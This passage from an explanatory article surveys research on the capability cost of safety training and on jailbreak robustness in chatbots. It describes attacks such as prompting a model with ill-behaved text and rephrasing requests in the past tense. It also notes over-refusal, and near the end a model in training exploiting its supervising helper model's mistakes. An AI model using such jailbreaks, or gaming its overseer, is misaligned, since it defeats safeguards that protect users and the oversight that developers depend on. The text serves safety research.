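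In an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with human feedback, researchers could not isolate the model's ill-behaved part, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text to prompt the original. The original model began behaving badly after about three sentences. Placing an instruction to behave well before the prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The conclusion depends on the mixture assumption, and a real model may not contain a part that stays ill-behaved under every prompt. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier that blocks harmful answers could still stop the attack. The most important gap for the comparison with images is that the theorem contains no measure of capability or helpfulness. It limits how robust a model can be, but it does not show that robustness reduces either one. Robustness would involve a trade-off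 if every way of bringing α to zero also removed useful abilities, but the theorem does not address whether this is so.

### The cost of steering

A later paper from the same group, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), does derive a loss of capability. It studies steering, in which a developer adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden layers while it runs. The developer finds the vector by comparing the model's internal activity on examples of good and bad behaviour.

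Let r be the strength of the steering, B the average behaviour score and P the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. With B₀ and P₀ for the values without steering, the two bounds are

$$B(r) \ge \tanh\!\big(ar + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big), \qquad P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,k\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2r^2\big)}$$

The constant a measures how well the vector separates good answers from bad ones, c measures how much it disturbs unrelated answers, and k, which is at most 1, allows for slack in the bound. Near r = 0, the first bound rises in proportion to r, while the second falls in proportion to r². The difference comes from the two main assumptions, that the vector consistently favours good behaviour and that it affects unrelated answers at random. Random changes help the correct answer about as often as they hurt it, so their effects mostly cancel when they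 are small.

With a = 1, c = 0.4 and k = 1, a model that starts with a score of −0.5 and an 80% chance of a correct answer has these bounds:

| Steering strength r | Lowest behaviour score | Highest chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 79.7% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 78.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 30.8% |

Moderate steering therefore brings most of the benefit with a small part of the loss. Wolf and colleagues found curves of these shapes for Llama 2 13B, measuring helpfulness with MMLU questions and programming problems. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn behaviour from bad to good, with only a moderate loss of correct answers.

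The second bound contains r², so steering a model towards harmful behaviour lowers the bound as much as steering it towards safe behaviour. The loss comes from disturbing the model in either direction. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning need not have this effect, because it makes many small changes and can train several behaviours at once. Their trade-off is therefore contingent, in the sense used for images, because it is specific to one method of alignment.

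### How far a model has to drift

A limit that applies to every method comes from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Many methods score each answer y to a prompt x with a reward r(x, y) and train the model to earn more reward without drifting far from the original. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and a setting λ determines how heavily it counts against the reward. The best possible model is

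$$\pi(y\,|\,x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\,|\,x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

and its gain in average reward is exactly

$$\lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})\big]$$

For a given amount of drift from the original model, there is a limit to how much reward any method can gain. In tests on safety and summarisation, three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) gained much less than this limit allows. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit but takes about N times the computation for each answer. Current training methods therefore change models more than their gains in reward require.

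Drift is only a proxy for lost capability. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential factor in the formula is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the best model answers that prompt as before. A reward that concerned only dangerous requests would therefore leave the answers to algebra questions unchanged. The limit on reward and drift is inherent, but it need not reduce capability.

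Real training falls short of this ideal partly because the same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an update meant for dangerous requests can also change its answers to algebra questions. Reward models also make mistakes, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from those mistakes grows exponentially as λ shrinks and the model has more freedom to exploit them.

### Safety training as forgetting

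*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the alignment tax to this sharing of weights. A network that learns a new task often forgets an old one, because the updates change weights that the old task needs. If safety training has the same effect, developers should be able to reduce the loss of capability by restricting the updates.

The method, orthogonal gradient projection, adds these steps to ordinary safety training:

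1. The program takes a small set of general examples for each ability it should protect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss on each set. These gradients are the directions in which a change to the weights affects the protected abilities most.
3. It computes the usual safety gradient g and removes the part that lies along those directions.
4. It updates the weights with what remains, and recomputes the protected directions every few steps.

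If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected directions, the remaining gradient is

$$\tilde g = g - U\,(U^\top g)$$

For example, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the program uses (0, 4). A small enough step in this direction barely changes the protected losses.

Sun and colleagues trained two chatbots on 10,000 safety examples, first on model answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better on every test, and the first two measure safety:

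| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Standard training | With projection | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Standard training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
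| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, standard training lowered the instruction-following score by 12.4 points. Projection recovered 12.0 of those points while safety hardly changed, so that loss was clearly avoidable. However, the MMLU score fell further with projection than without it. On Llama, projection recovered 14.4 of the 24.0 points lost on instruction following, but the WildChat safety score fell by 13.6 points. Some of the improvement on Llama may therefore come from weaker safety training, much as a lower β in TRADES raises standard accuracy but reduces robustness.

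The method also protects mainly the abilities its developers choose. In a test on Qwen with only the second kind of training, the SimpleQA score was 3.2 when the program protected truthfulness and 1.9 when it protected only helpfulness. Besides forgetting, Sun and colleagues list poor training data, badly specified goals and miscalibrated refusals as causes of the tax. Projection added a moderate amount of computation. In one comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and 4 hours 5 minutes when they mixed in general data.

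### Safety data before post-training

Developers can also start earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a tempting but harmful option and reject it.

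The models were tested on 4,174 questions that each offer an aligned and a misaligned action. On one set of questions, the added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On a second set, which had no matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after identical post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model given the added documents did so 9% of the time.

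Tice and colleagues describe the effect on general capabilities as marginal. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. The loss was larger on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, where the score fell from 66% to 55% with documents throughout training. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The score for following instructions did not change.

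It is hard to tell how much of this loss is real. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how much the scores vary by chance. Inserting the documents throughout training also changed the order of the training data. Inserting them late led to a smaller loss, which suggests that timing or data order may account for part of it. An average loss of two to four points is small compared with the change in behaviour. However, the models are far smaller than current chatbots, and the questions measure what a model chooses in a described situation, with no attacker involved.

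### Where the comparison weakens

Most safety training shows a model the behaviour its developers want on fairly ordinary requests, without an attacker searching for the worst possible prompt at every step. The image results therefore apply more directly to the adversarially trained chatbots described earlier, whose main fault was refusing too many harmless requests.

In most of the image experiments, a network learned its task and its robustness together, from the same limited set of pictures. A language model, by contrast, has already learned mathematics and programming when safety training begins, so the main problem with those abilities is preserving them. A shortage of data may still explain over-refusal, because the model needs examples to learn which suspicious-looking requests are harmless.

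The theorems about images depend on ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change the image, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that no such limit applies to the text an attacker can send a chatbot. This could make full robustness harder to achieve than it is for images. But chatbots could also be easier to protect in one respect, because their harmful outputs can be detected. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon has to get them from the chatbot, and a second model can read the answer and block it. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by replacing the picture, and checking the output doesn't help because the label "cat" looks the same whether or not an attack has taken place.

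Text also has no single correct label. Schwinn and colleagues note that people disagree about what counts as harmful and that developers aim for different behaviour. Some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The measured trade-off can therefore change with the grader's rules even when the model stays the same. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, two laboratories testing the same network will agree on its standard accuracy.

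### Low costs and weak attacks

The lesson about measurement carries over better than any figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training. A small loss of capability means little if the defence fails against a stronger attack. According to Schwinn and colleagues, researchers eventually defeated more than 50 published defences, often with standard methods that already existed when the defences appeared.

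Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. Gradient attacks on images nearly always defeat an undefended network, so a failed attack is evidence that a defence works. Automatic attacks on text must search through discrete words, and they often fail even against undefended models. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that people still found better jailbreaks than automatic attacks did. By then, one group had reached a success rate of nearly 100% by combining handwritten attacks with automatic search. Testing a large model is also expensive, so fewer outsiders check published defences.

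The R2D2 chatbot, whose robustness and helpfulness both looked much worse in later tests, shows how this can distort a cost estimate. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, therefore recorded attack results with the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the grader, and each defence's robustness with its loss of usefulness.

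By this standard, the small capability losses in the two training studies are provisional. Tice and colleagues did not report jailbreak tests. Sun and colleagues ran one automatic jailbreak on Qwen, which succeeded 82% of the time against the original model, 54% after standard training on pairs of answers and 24% with projection. This is encouraging, but they say that attacks adapted to the method and attacks spread over several messages still need testing.

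Schwinn and colleagues recommend simpler tests whose results need no interpretation. For example, developers could train a model to withhold a key unless the user enters a secret phrase. Researchers would know that a successful input exists, so if an attack failed to find one, they could attribute the failure to the attack. They also discuss the objection that such tests leave out much of what happens in practice. Automatic attacks, for instance, had missed the trick of putting a request in the past tense, which people found by studying real chatbots.

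### Raising the attacker's cost

A company might reply that its safeguards don't have to stop every attack, as long as they make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. FAR AI also sets a low bar in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, where it counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would accept, for example, people tricking an AI into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. Even so, in 2023 it estimated a 20% chance of meeting this standard before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance of never meeting it.

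A lower standard should also reduce what developers give up for robustness, because they can concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes. FAR AI imagines a self-driving car that earns one point for reaching its destination and three for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, but loses ten for crashing. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the car would still lose points for crashing.

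Schwinn and colleagues mention that deployed systems can make attacks harder by filtering requests and answers and by monitoring users who send unusually many requests. Like the classifiers described earlier, these measures need not reduce the chatbot's abilities. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but about three sentences were enough for an attack in their experiment, so a limit short enough to prevent attacks would make a chatbot almost unusable.

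The reply is strongest when every attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If one person can find a jailbreak and publish it, thousands of others can use it without repeating that work, so the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone. The reply is also weaker for harms so serious that a single success would be a disaster.

It helps least with FAR AI's main concern, a helper model that supervises the training of a more powerful one. Training rewards the more powerful model for whatever the helper approves, so it searches for the helper's mistakes over a very large number of attempts. FAR AI's Go experiments suggest that such a search may need relatively little computation. Its researchers used less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to train an adversary that beat it in 97% of their games.
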